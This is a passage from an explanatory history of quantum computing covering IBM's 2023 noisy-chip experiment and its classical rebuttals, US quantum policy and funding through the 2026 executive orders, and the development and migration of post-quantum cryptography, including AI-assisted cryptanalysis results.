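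The team got that far by using zero-noise extrapolation, which estimates what the averages would have been without noise. They measured the chip's errors, then added more of the same kinds to raise the noise to 1.2 and 1.6 times its normal level. If the three noise levels gave averages of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.33, for example, these would lie on an exponential curve that reaches 1 at zero noise, so the estimate would be 1. One of the team's estimates took 384,000 runs. The method corrects averages, not individual runs, and can be biased if the real curve has a different shape from the one fitted.

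For five steps, the corrected results agreed well with exact calculations. For harder circuits, the team compared the chip with two standard approximate methods, which failed when the qubits became strongly entangled. In two of these comparisons, the classical calculations took 8 and 30 hours per data point on a 64-core processor, while the quantum computer took about 4 and 9.5 hours. Kim and colleagues did not claim a proven speedup, and they expected their results to motivate better classical methods.

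Those methods appeared the same month. In *Efficient tensor network simulation of IBM's Eagle kicked Ising experiment*, Tindall, Fishman and colleagues (2023) simulated the magnet more accurately than the chip had. IBM's team had simulated it with one method designed for qubits in a line and another for qubits in a square grid, but their chip has neither layout. Each of its qubits has at most three neighbours, and the loops of connected qubits are long, so the layout looks locally like a branching tree. Tindall and colleagues used an approximation that is exact on trees.

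*Quantum Advantage* (Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new method took less than ten seconds on a laptop for the five-step circuit. Tomislav Begušić and Garnet Chan also published a different approach in June 2023, in *Fast classical simulation of evidence for the utility of quantum computing*. By September, *Efficient tensor network simulation of IBM's largest quantum processors* (Patra, 2023) had extended the simulation to layouts of 433 and 1,121 qubits.

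The 20-step circuit is less settled. Kshetrimayum and colleagues, most of whom work for Multiverse Computing, which develops this kind of classical software, acknowledge that the classical methods disagree over a range of angles. Without an exact answer there, nobody can say whether the chip was right. The experiment stood for only about two weeks as evidence that anyone needed the machine, but it did show that a noisy 127-qubit machine can produce accurate averages where exact answers exist, which was far from obvious beforehand.

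A year later, *A polynomial-time classical algorithm for noisy quantum circuits* (2024) gave more general evidence that ordinary computers can efficiently simulate noisy circuits that lack error correction.

### From NISQ to the megaquop machine

In 2021 Preskill still thought the hybrid methods were worth trying, but wrote that beating classical programs refined over decades was "a lot to ask". In December 2024 he spoke again at the conference where he had coined the term NISQ seven years earlier. In the published talk, *Beyond NISQ* (Preskill, 2025), he said that nobody had shown a quantum advantage for any commercially valuable NISQ application, and that he knew of no persuasive theoretical argument that one would be found without error correction.

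Preskill proposed a new target, the "megaquop" machine, which could run about a million quantum operations. It would need an error rate of around one in a million per logical gate (last column of the first table). He imagined a machine with about 100 logical qubits and guessed that tens of thousands of good physical qubits might be enough to build it. He expected physicists to learn from it and hoped for useful results about materials, but would not promise a commercial application. Quantinuum's encoded two-qubit operations still fail about 70 times in a million, well above the error rate a megaquop machine would need.

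Companies also shifted their plans toward error correction. IBM had built chips with 127, 433 and then 1,121 qubits before turning to a smaller chip with better qubits. In June 2025 it announced a plan to build a fault-tolerant machine by 2029 that would have 200 logical qubits and run 100 million operations. Amazon's Ocelot chip, also from 2025, uses qubits that suppress bit flips in hardware, so the error-correcting code mainly has to correct phase flips.

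It is harder to say how many people moved. Cerezo and colleagues cite about 50 papers on barren plateaus alone, which suggests a large theoretical effort in a few years. One sign of the return is that Google's 2024 paper on error correction below threshold lists Farhi, a co-inventor of QAOA, and the five people who wrote the original barren plateau paper. Company papers often list whole departments, so these six may not all have changed subject, but the list does show that one laboratory employed people with both interests.

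### What the near-term programme was worth

The hardware work seems to have been worthwhile, because noisy and error-corrected machines both need stable qubits, accurate gates, careful calibration and a good model of the noise. IBM's 2023 experiment depended on coherence times that nobody had previously achieved on a superconducting chip of that size. Engineers who learned to run such chips gained skills that error correction also requires. The promise of early applications probably helped fund this work, although investment was already rising before Preskill named the era.

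Some NISQ algorithms may also remain useful on error-corrected machines. In November 2026 Quantum.world reported that Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase had run QAOA on 12 error-corrected logical qubits, using 97 physical ones, though not every part of the computation was fault-tolerant. Preskill expects the methods for reducing noise in averages to be useful on logical qubits too.

The theoretical work is harder to defend as a route to applications. Wecker, Hastings and Troyer had analysed the measurement problem in 2015, and McClean and colleagues described barren plateaus two months after Preskill's paper first appeared. Researchers then worked for years on circuits that avoided the plateaus, but many of these circuits turned out to be easy to simulate. They learned a good deal about the limits of short circuits, and classical simulation improved because of the competition. But some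 of those theorists could instead have looked for lower-overhead error-correcting codes or for algorithms to run on a megaquop machine. When Preskill asked in 2024 what such a machine would be good for, the question was still open.

Work on error correction continued in the meantime, and it was probably limited more by hardware than by a shortage of theorists. The loss was therefore probably smaller than the number of papers suggests. Companies were competing for theorists, as Preskill found when hiring postdocs, but the same companies later paid for much of the work on error correction.

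## Company laboratories and the National Quantum Initiative Act

A few companies employed quantum theorists in the 1990s, but most had no plan to sell a quantum computer. IBM had worked in the field the longest. Landauer and Bennett were studying the physics of computing there decades before Shor's algorithm, and IBM's Almaden laboratory used molecules to factor 15 in 2001. IBM then moved its experiments to superconducting chips.

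In May 2016 IBM connected a five-qubit chip to the internet and let anyone run circuits on it for free. Students could now see how noise in a real quantum chip corrupts results, which had previously required a place in one of a few laboratories. Users gained no computing power, since a laptop can simulate five qubits instantly. IBM got publicity and thousands of programmers who knew its software.

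### Hiring whole laboratories

Microsoft started with mathematics, setting up Station Q at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2005 under Michael Freedman, who had won a Fields Medal for work in topology. Freedman's group pursued Kitaev's idea of storing information in a form that local noise cannot disturb. For about a decade they mainly worked on theory and supported experiments at universities. In late 2016 Microsoft hired some of the experimenters, including Leo Kouwenhoven from Delft and Charles Marcus from Copenhagen. In 2025 physicists were still arguing about whether Microsoft's qubit existed.

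In September 2014 Google hired John Martinis and much of his team from the University of California, Santa Barbara. Earlier that year the team had reported two-qubit gates that failed about six times in 1,000, close to the surface code's threshold. IARPA, ARDA's successor, had helped pay for that work, so Google acquired a working laboratory built partly with public money. Martinis kept his professorship. He left Google in 2020, and the laboratory later made the Willow chip.

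Many of the start-ups also grew out of academic groups.

| Company | Where its founders came from | Type of qubit |
|---|---|---|
| IonQ | Maryland and Duke | Trapped ions |
| Quantum Circuits | Yale | Superconducting |
| QuEra | Harvard and MIT | Neutral atoms |
| PsiQuantum | Bristol and Imperial College London | Photons |
| Silicon Quantum Computing | University of New South Wales | Phosphorus atoms in silicon |

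One of IonQ's two founders was Chris Monroe, the lead author of the 1995 paper on the first quantum gate.

Nobody seems to have a good count of how many academics moved to companies. Brookings' *What to do while pursuing the promise of quantum computing* cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that in 2022 there was one qualified candidate for every three quantum jobs. Investment in start-ups had doubled to $1.4 billion between 2020 and 2021. In 1999 the field had the opposite problem, too few stable posts. Several of the best-known people who moved kept academic posts, so universities lost less than a list of names suggests. For example, two Caltech professors ran Amazon's quantum computing laboratory on the Caltech campus.

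Companies brought more secrecy, though perhaps less than one would expect. IBM, Google and Quantinuum still publish major results, presumably because investors and recruits want evidence. Patents limit who may use an invention but do not hide much, since an applicant normally has to disclose how it works. Methods for making good chips are easier to keep as trade secrets, and outsiders have no reliable way to measure how much companies hold back.

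Governments have added their own restrictions. The United States put export controls on advanced quantum computers in 2024. The NSF plans to bar lead researchers on its grants from collaborations involving certain "Restricted Entities" starting in fiscal year 2027, according to *Quantum Law & Policy Briefing* (Qui, Willis and Kesselman, 2026).

### From the 2009 report to the lobbying of 2017

While companies were hiring, researchers were asking the US government for steadier support. In January 2009 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal research, published *A Federal Vision for Quantum Information Science*. It proposed building a scientific foundation for controlling quantum matter and for learning what quantum computers can and cannot do.

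Researchers met in Virginia that April to respond. Their *Report of the Workshop on Quantum Information Science* (2009) blamed "unsteady support" from American agencies for a brain drain to Canada, Europe, Asia, Australia and Israel. They asked for stable funding for curiosity-driven basic research. They thought large general-purpose quantum computers were probably decades away, and that the most important quantum technologies might be ones nobody had yet imagined. Like the advisers of 1999, they were asking for money for their own field, but institutes such as Waterloo's were in fact recruiting abroad.

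Dave Bacon, a theorist at the University of Washington, wanted something more definite than the federal report. In *A National Initiative to Build a Quantum Computer*, a post on his blog, The Quantum Pontiff, he pointed out that the report never mentioned building one as a goal. He thought that ion traps and superconducting qubits would soon be ready for a large engineering project, and that universities were badly suited to run one. One reader replied that a big push could fail just because it started too early, and that such a failure would damage the field. A commenter from D-Wave predicted that his company's designers and factory would almost certainly produce a gate-based machine well before any government effort did.

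Bacon, who later joined Google, chose the right two technologies, but his critic was probably right about the date. In 2009 the transmon was two years old, and nobody had operated superconducting gates near the error-correction threshold. D-Wave's claims about itself were wrong, though companies eventually did most of the engineering.

In July 2016 the National Science and Technology Council published another report, *Advancing Quantum Information Science*. It put federal spending at about $200 million a year and listed the obstacles as boundaries between disciplines, a shortage of trained people, gaps in manufacturing and unstable funding. Most of these complaints were at least seven years old, but the competition had changed. That year the European Union announced a €1 billion quantum programme, and China launched a satellite for quantum communication.

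The National Photonics Initiative, an alliance of optics companies and scientific societies, used this competition to argue for a national programme in 2017. Monroe and the Oregon physicist Michael Raymer led the scientific side of the campaign. The House science committee held a hearing that October, and in 2018 the alliance proposed spending about $800 million over five years. The campaign fits Glickman's account of how the field won support. Monroe's university group and his company both stood to gain from the programme.

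Congress changed the bill's funding limits before passing it. According to the American Institute of Physics, one amended version would have authorized up to $550 million over five years for the NSF and NIST, including $60 million a year for NIST. The final law raised NIST's limit to $80 million a year and added the Department of Energy, which runs the large national laboratories. The House and Senate agreed on the text in December 2018, and President Trump signed it on 21 December.

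### What the Act did

The U.S. Congress usually authorizes a programme in one law and funds it in another. The *National Quantum Initiative Act* (2018) was an authorizing law. It set upper limits on spending for fiscal years 2019 to 2023, and the agencies had to find the money in their ordinary budgets.

| Agency | Work authorized | Limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Research, measurement standards and a consortium with industry | $80 million |
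| NSF | Two to five university research and teaching centres | $10 million per centre |
| Department of Energy | Two to five research centres | $25 million per centre |

With five centres at each agency, the limits add up to $255 million a year, or $1.275 billion over five years. The Act also provided for general quantum research programmes at the NSF and the Department of Energy but did not specify funding for them.

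Each centre could run for five years and then compete for renewal, and an agency could close one that performed badly. This funding was steadier than the Army's three-year grants but much less permanent than an endowment. The Department of Energy opened five centres in 2020, each led by a national laboratory, and the NSF eventually had five as well. NIST's consortium had more than 250 members by 2024, including over 180 companies.

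The rest of the Act dealt with coordination, which Henry Everitt's informal group had once handled in two meetings a year. The Act created a National Quantum Coordination Office in the White House, with staff on loan from the agencies. A subcommittee of agency officials had to write five-year plans and an annual budget report. An advisory committee from industry, universities and federal laboratories had to assess progress at least every two years. These arrangements run until December 2029 unless the president extends them.

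Congress required goals, priorities and "metrics" for a ten-year plan, but it did not ask anyone to build a quantum computer, and the agencies never supplied proper measures. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Updating the National Strategy Could Promote U.S. Leadership* that the national strategy still had no performance measures for quantum computing. The strategy also did not specify what resources the work needed or which agency was responsible for what. By contrast, ARDA's roadmap had named a number of qubits and a year, so people could later see that the field had missed its goals.

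### What the agencies spent

Spending far exceeded the Act's limits, as the National Science and Technology Council's *National Quantum Initiative Supplement to the President's FY 2025 Budget* (2024) shows.

| Fiscal year | Limits in the 2018 Act, with ten centres | Reported federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $255 million | $456 million |
| 2020 | $255 million | $690 million |
| 2021 | $255 million | $851 million |
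| 2022 | $255 million | $1,041 million |
| 2023 | $255 million | $1,036 million |
| 2024 | None set | $1,006 million (approved) |
| 2025 | None set | $998 million (requested) |

The limits column covers only named activities at three agencies, while the spending column includes everything those agencies did in the field, plus work at the Defense Department, NASA and Homeland Security. The council does not list the intelligence agencies in the spending total, so some of their work is presumably missing.

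Federal quantum spending was rising before the Act passed, so the Act does not explain the whole increase. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 115-389* put earlier spending at $200 million to $250 million a year, with about $30 million each at the NSF and NIST. By fiscal year 2019, which began almost three months before the Act became law, the total was already $456 million. Better counting may explain some of that jump, but some of it was real, since AIP reported that the Department of Energy had announced $218 million in quantum awards in September 2018. The Act probably contributed most to the growth after 2019, a good part of which came from the new centres.

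Only about a fifth of the money, around $200 million a year, went to quantum computing. The rest paid for sensors, networks, basic physics and supporting technology. NSF quantum funding had reached $230 million by 2024, more than seven times the Senate's earlier figure.

### The lapse and the 2026 order

The Act's funding limits expired in September 2023. In June 2026 the House Republican Policy Committee's *Ushering in the New Frontier of Quantum Innovation* described the whole Act as expired, but the coordination office, the subcommittee and the advisory committee all remained in law. A 2022 statute had authorized further quantum work at NIST and the Department of Energy. Congress kept providing about $1 billion a year, and the department renewed its five centres in 2025. The lapse therefore did little visible harm to budgets, but it left agencies without agreed sums to plan around.

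Ten senators, five from each party, introduced a bill to renew the Act in January 2026. The Senate commerce committee approved it unanimously on 14 April (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Led by Young and Cantwell, National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act Unanimously Passes*, 2026). One of the bill's seven amendments would have the NSF's centres use existing data centres and communication networks for demonstrations (Nextgov, *Senate committee approves quantum reauthorization bill with 7 amendments*, 2026). The House science committee passed its own version within weeks. Neither version had become law by late June.

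The president acted first, signing an order on quantum research and a separate one on encryption on 22 June 2026. The research order, the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), directs agencies to pursue a quantum computer large enough for scientific discovery and to deliver at least one to a Department of Energy site. Bacon had asked for roughly this 17 years earlier. The order also calls for a national centre to test quantum computers, a new national strategy and a larger FBI team to protect the field from spying.

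The order gave no date for the machine. The widely reported 2028 target came from the administration's statements. In *Trump signs orders calling for a powerful quantum computer by 2028*, Stanciuc (2026) noted that nobody had yet defined "powerful enough for scientific research". The order gave the energy secretary 90 days to set the technical requirements.

The largest sums went to companies. In May the Commerce Department had signed letters of intent with nine of them for about $2.013 billion, according to Qiu and Kesselman (2026), in *Law and Policy Briefing*. IBM would get $1 billion for a factory making superconducting wafers, and the chip maker GlobalFoundries $375 million. Stanciuc reports that several companies, including D-Wave, Rigetti and Infleqtion, were due to get $100 million each, and that the government would take shares in return. IBM's $1 billion equals about five years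 of federal spending on quantum computing research. Letters of intent are not final contracts, so the sums could still change.

### DARPA's test of the companies

A government that plans to buy quantum computers, or shares in the companies that make them, needs to know which designs might work. DARPA began investigating this in July 2024 through its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative. The initiative's manager, Joe Altepeter, who calls himself a quantum computing sceptic, asks each company whether it can build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033. DARPA defines such a computer as one whose computations are worth more than they cost.

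1. In the first stage, which takes six months, a company describes its design and explains why it could work.
2. In the second, which takes a year, it presents a research plan, and DARPA's experts look for technical risks that could sink it.
3. In the last stage, which has no fixed length, the experts test the company's hardware to see whether it can really grow into the proposed machine.

All of the companies could pass, or none, because they are not competing for a single prize. PsiQuantum and Microsoft had reached the final phase of an earlier DARPA programme in February 2025. By April DARPA had added 16 more companies. In November 2025 it announced that 11 had moved to the second stage, including IBM, IonQ, Quantinuum and QuEra. The 11 also included Diraq and Silicon Quantum Computing, which both grew out of research at the University of New South Wales.

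Passing a stage means experts found the plan credible enough to study further, which is much weaker than showing that the machine will work. Still, the programme is one of the few independent checks on claims like Microsoft's, although the public learns who advanced but not why.

The Commerce Department's choices differed from DARPA's. Rigetti and D-Wave were both on the reported list for $100 million, although Rigetti was not among the 11 companies and D-Wave was not an announced participant in the initiative. Commerce may have had other reasons, such as keeping manufacturing in the country, but a benchmarking programme should inform this kind of decision.

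### The mission agencies in the 1990s and in 2026

DARPA's question about complete machines resembles the one the Army Research Office asked about qubits in 1995. But private investors now pay for much of the work, so DARPA can examine far more designs than it could afford to develop.

The mission agencies have continued to pay for research. DARPA, IARPA and the Army Research Office, along with the NSF and companies, funded a 2023 experiment that ran algorithms on 48 logical qubits made from neutral atoms. In August 2026 the House was due to consider a 68 per cent increase in the military's yearly quantum budget, to $567 million, according to The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Lawmakers Reportedly Pushing Higher Defense Spending on Quantum* (2026).

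Intelligence and defence agencies have less control over the field than they once did. In the 1990s the NSA could influence its direction by choosing whom to fund. Under the 2026 order, intelligence and defence officials must report every year on what commercial quantum computers mean for national security, so part of their role is now to monitor technology that others are building. The order also makes the government an early customer, which is meant to win back some influence.

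### Two complaints about the money

Some critics think the government is backing an industry too soon. Brookings argued in 2025 that a national quantum computing project on the scale of the Apollo programme was premature, because no type of quantum computer had a clear path to the size that useful problems require. Such a project could also take people and money from quantum sensors, which are closer to being useful, and from replacing vulnerable encryption. Error correction has improved a good deal since then, especially in trapped ions, so the technical part of this argument is now weaker.

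Rigetti had revenue of about $10 million in 2024, more than half of it from the US government, and D-Wave's was slightly lower. For each company, $100 million would equal roughly ten years of sales at that rate. Once the government owns shares in these companies, it will also be their customer and examiner. Officials who have to defend an investment may find it harder to publish a bad test result. Supporters can answer that shares would at least give taxpayers part of any profits, which ordinary research grants do not.

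The opposite complaint is that basic science gets too little. *Quantum Information Science Landscape 2025* (2025) reports that for fiscal year 2026 the administration asked to keep the NSF's quantum funding flat at $231 million while cutting the agency's total budget by more than 55 per cent. Congress rejected most of that cut, but the request shows how protecting a field by name can leave out research that later contributes to it. For example, the work on clocks that led to the first quantum gate would not have counted as quantum computing when it began.

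Total federal research spending on quantum information has also been flat since 2022, so it has fallen after inflation. Participants in the 2009 workshop had wanted steady support for curiosity-driven research, but the biggest new commitment, $2 billion from the Commerce Department, is mainly for companies.

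## Cryptography that resists quantum computers

On 22 June 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to pursue a large quantum computer. The same day, he signed *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an order to replace the encryption that such a machine would break. Replacements already existed because cryptographers had spent two decades developing post-quantum cryptography, which consists of encryption and signatures that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist quantum attack.

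Quantum computers mainly threaten public-key systems. Shor's algorithm breaks RSA, and it also breaks the elliptic-curve systems that most websites use, because they rely on discrete logarithms. Ciphers in which both sides already share a secret key are much safer, because the best general quantum attack on them is Grover's search, and doubling the key length makes up for it.

### Why waiting was unsafe

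An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today, store it, and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists. US agencies warned about this in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023). By December 2026, the NSA (2026) was saying that adversaries were already doing this.

Michele Mosca, who worked on the early magnetic resonance experiments and later co-founded Waterloo's quantum institute, put the problem into an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until someone has a machine that breaks it. There is a problem if

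x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 15 years (x), needs 10 years to change its systems (y), and expects the machine in 20 years (z). Then x + y exceeds z by 5 years. Records sent in year 4 are safe because they need protection only until year 19, but records sent in year 9 need it until year 24, so an eavesdropper could read them four years too early. The same problem affects everything sent between years 5 and 10, and the hospital can avoid it only by starting the change sooner or completing it faster.

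Nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to break current public-key cryptography, but even a small chance of an early machine justifies starting to replace it. In 2015 Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would break RSA with 2,048-bit keys by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. As of December 2026, no quantum computer is publicly known to have done so, the outcome his first estimate implied was likely.

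Signatures are less urgent, since a forgery is only useful while people still trust the key. The main exception is equipment with a signature check built into its hardware. The NSA warns that these checks may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so a device bought now could accept forged software in the 2040s.

### Encryption from noisy equations

Most of the new encryption relies on learning with errors, the noisy-equations problem that Mahadev's protocol also assumes to be hard. In a toy version, the two secret numbers are x = 3 and y = 5, and only remainders after division by 97 are kept. The owner publishes three noisy equations but keeps the errors secret.

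| Left side | True value | Error | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x + 20y | 33 | +1 | 34 |
| 41x + 7y | 61 | −1 | 60 |
| 8x + 60y | 33 | +2 | 35 |

To send one bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the equations. Adding the first and third gives 18x + 80y ≈ 69. The sender leaves the 69 unchanged to send a 0, or adds 48, about half of 97, to send a 1. Adding 48 gives 117, which leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 97. The owner knows x and y, so can calculate that 18x + 80y is really 66. Subtracting 66 from 20 gives −46, and adding 97 gives 51. That is close to 48, so the bit was 1. For a 0, the result would have been 3, the sum of the two equations' errors.

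An eavesdropper could find x and y with school algebra if there were no errors, but every step of the algebra multiplies and combines the errors until they obscure the answer. Trying all 9,409 pairs would work here, but trying every combination is impractical for even the smallest version of ML-KEM, the main new standard, which has 512 unknowns and a modulus of 3,329.

The name "lattice" comes from a geometric view of the same problem. The error-free values for all possible secrets form a lattice, a regular grid of points, and the published values are a point slightly off the grid. Finding the nearest grid point is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions the best practical methods take exponential time.

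Shor's algorithm needs a function that repeats exactly, and the errors in learning with errors prevent exact repetition. Oded Regev, who introduced learning with errors in 2005, had earlier linked lattice problems to finding a hidden reflection, rather than the hidden shift that Shor's algorithm finds. A quantum computer can quickly gather enough data to determine the reflection, but nobody knows how to compute it from that data in polynomial time. Regev also proved that anyone who could solve random learning-with-errors problems could use a quantum computer to solve the hardest cases of some standard lattice problems. This makes it unlikely that the encryption happens to use an easy special case, although the proof is too loose to guarantee much about keys of practical size.

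None of this proves that a fast quantum attack is impossible. In April 2024 Yilei Chen, a cryptographer in Beijing, posted a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors. Specialists took it seriously, and two of them found the mistake eight days later.

The standards also save space by using lattices with a structure that an attacker may be able to exploit. In a structured lattice, one short list of numbers generates a whole block of equations, so the public key can be much smaller. The smallest ML-KEM public key takes 800 bytes, compared with about 9,600 for FrodoKEM, a similar scheme without the structure.

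### From Leuven to the NIST competition

The first PQCrypto workshop met in Leuven, Belgium, in May 2006. Its participants could build on older ideas, such as the encryption based on error-correcting codes that Robert McEliece had proposed in 1978, a year after RSA's inventors first described their system. McEliece's scheme needed very large keys, and nobody had much reason to use it. For most of the decade after the workshop, post-quantum cryptography was an academic speciality with little commercial demand.

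In August 2015 the NSA announced that it would move to quantum-resistant algorithms, and advised organisations that had not yet adopted its recommended elliptic-curve systems not to spend much on doing so. The agency gave little explanation, and some cryptographers wondered whether it had discovered an attack on elliptic curves. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two specialists in the subject, wrote a paper on the competing theories.

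NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, issued its call for proposals for quantum-resistant cryptography in December 2016. It had good reason to work in public, because the Snowden documents had pointed to an NSA back door in a random number generator it had standardised. It had also run open competitions before, including the one that chose AES, the most widely used cipher.

NIST's call for proposals defined what counted as a break. An encryption scheme had to prevent an attacker from telling a real key from a random one, even if the attacker could have up to 2⁶⁴ chosen ciphertexts decrypted. Breaking the weakest permitted version had to be at least as hard as searching for a 128-bit AES key, for both ordinary and quantum attackers. NIST also suggested limits on how many gates a quantum attacker could run in sequence. Designers could test a proposal against these requirements without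 knowing whether a future quantum computer would use ions, atoms or superconducting chips.

NIST accepted 69 submissions as complete in 2017. It cut these to 26 in 2019 and to seven finalists and eight alternates in 2020. In July 2022 it selected its first schemes, including the lattice schemes Kyber and Dilithium, according to *NoMod* (2025). The first three standards followed in August 2024, according to CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026).

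| Scheme | Original name | Purpose | Based on | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Kyber | Agreeing on a secret key | Structured lattices | 2022 |
| ML-DSA | Dilithium | Signatures | Structured lattices | 2022 |
| SLH-DSA | SPHINCS+ | Signatures | Hash functions | 2022 |
| FN-DSA | Falcon | Signatures | Structured lattices | 2022 |
| HQC | HQC | Agreeing on a secret key | Error-correcting codes | 2025 |

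NIST added HQC in March 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM, in case someone found a weakness in lattices.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow, one of three finalists for signatures, was one of two candidates that failed very late. Its public key was a set of quadratic equations that are easy to solve for anyone who knows a hidden subspace. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found a way to recover that subspace by solving a much smaller set of equations. Breaking the smallest version took him 53 hours on a laptop. Rainbow had been public since 2005, and the attack came five months before NIST announced its choices.

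SIKE relied on secret paths between elliptic curves. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept it in the competition for further study. By early August Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, at the University of Leuven, had published an attack that broke the smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. SIKE's underlying design, then eleven years old, required users to reveal what their secret path did to a few extra points. Castryck and Decru used this information and a theorem from 1997 to test guesses about the path one step at a time.

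Neither attack used a quantum computer. A company that had replaced RSA with SIKE to protect itself against future quantum computers would have exposed its data to anyone with an ordinary computer. Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an elliptic-curve system, so an attacker would have had to break both. Such combinations, called hybrids, are still the best protection against a flaw in the new mathematics.

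Entrust's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026) describes SIKE's failure as the evaluation working as intended. That is fair, but Entrust is a security vendor, and there was some luck in the timing. If Beullens had published his attack on Rainbow a year later, NIST might already have chosen it. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who submitted several candidates, later calculated that 48 per cent of first-round submissions had a smallest version that turned out weaker than NIST required. His figure for the submissions NIST had picked for the second round was 36 per cent, which suggests that expert selection helped, but not by a huge amount.

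AI systems are now also used to test these schemes. HAWK was one of nine further signature schemes that NIST advanced in May 2026. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain kind of extra symmetry would reduce recovering HAWK's key to a problem on a lattice of about half the dimension, but they did not have such a symmetry. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found one, according to The Hacker News (2026). Since the work needed for a lattice attack grows exponentially with dimension, halving the dimension reduces that work to very roughly its square root. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University (2026) that the scheme had succeeded in getting people to test a new idea seriously.

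### How large a machine it would take

The other side of Mosca's inequality has also changed, in good part because of theorists' work. In 2012 a typical estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå of Sweden's KTH lowered the estimate to 20 million in 2019, and Gidney lowered it to under a million in 2025. In February 2026 the Sydney start-up Iceberg Quantum estimated fewer than 100,000.

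| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Connections between qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Neighbours on a grid |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Neighbours on a grid |
| Iceberg Quantum, 2026 | Under 100,000 | Longer | Some longer links |

All three assume that about one operation in 1,000 fails, that a cycle of error correction takes one microsecond, and that the control system can react to a measurement within ten microseconds. They also assume that errors are no worse in a huge machine than in a small one.

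Gidney's 2025 method works on small pieces of the huge numbers instead of storing them in full, packs idle logical qubits more densely, and makes magic states with fewer resources. It saves qubits partly by running for longer. Iceberg saves qubits by using codes that store many logical qubits together, but these codes need links between distant qubits, which are hard to build on a chip.

Neutral atoms can be moved around, so they suit such codes. In March 2026 a group from Caltech and the start-up Oratomic estimated that about 26,000 atoms could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in days, and that RSA-2048 would take ten to a hundred times longer. The same month Google estimated that the elliptic-curve attack would take under 500,000 superconducting qubits and a few minutes. Google withheld the circuit and published a cryptographic proof that it had one, a sign that it had started to treat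 resource estimates as sensitive.

The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell 200-fold in under seven years, with almost no change in the assumed quality of the hardware. Such a machine is still far away. Google's Willow chip has about a thousandth of the qubits in Iceberg's estimate, and nobody has run a long computation on even a few dozen well-protected logical qubits. But anyone who had planned a migration around the 2019 estimate and watched only the hardware would have badly overestimated how much time was left.

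### Migration

The NSA set out its requirements for classified systems in September 2022 and aimed to finish by 2035 (Nextgov, *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035*, 2022). The White House had set the same target for other federal systems that May. The June 2026 order brought the federal deadline forward to 2030 (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). Google has set itself a deadline of 2029. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

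If the US government meets the new deadline, its migration time, in Mosca's terms, will be about 14 years, counted from NIST's call. A message encrypted with RSA in 2029 that must stay secret for 25 years is safe only if nobody can break RSA with a quantum computer before 2054.

Key exchange has moved to post-quantum algorithms fastest. By October 2025 more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare used post-quantum key exchange, mostly because a few browser makers and hosting companies had switched it on. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH use it too. Post-quantum signatures have spread more slowly because they are less urgent and take up more space. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The hardest part is probably old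 equipment inside organisations, many of which do not know where they use encryption.

### The disclosures of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for the kind of structured lattice used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, an announcement Reuters had anticipated. For a lattice built from a fixed number of blocks, each of size n, the running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. The algorithm is slower than a polynomial-time one but much faster than an exponential-time one.

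The formula makes the attack look more dangerous than it is because it hides enormous constants. If every constant were 1, n = 256, the value used in both standards, would give 2⁶⁴ steps, which is within reach of large computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who had seen the results two weeks earlier, estimates that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations than that and are still infeasible. Stronger versions of the standards also add blocks rather than enlarge n, so the speedup does not apply directly to how they scale.

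Still, the result shows that the structure can help an attacker, which cryptographers had worried about for years. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will matter in practice. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on mainstream schemes of either kind. CIRG advises organisations to keep migrating, use the highest practical security level, and combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. It also wants NIST to standardise more alternatives, even inefficient ones.

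A second set of findings caused more alarm because nobody published it. On 2 December the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but wanted industry to upgrade quickly. The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to upgrade faster. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the faster transition.

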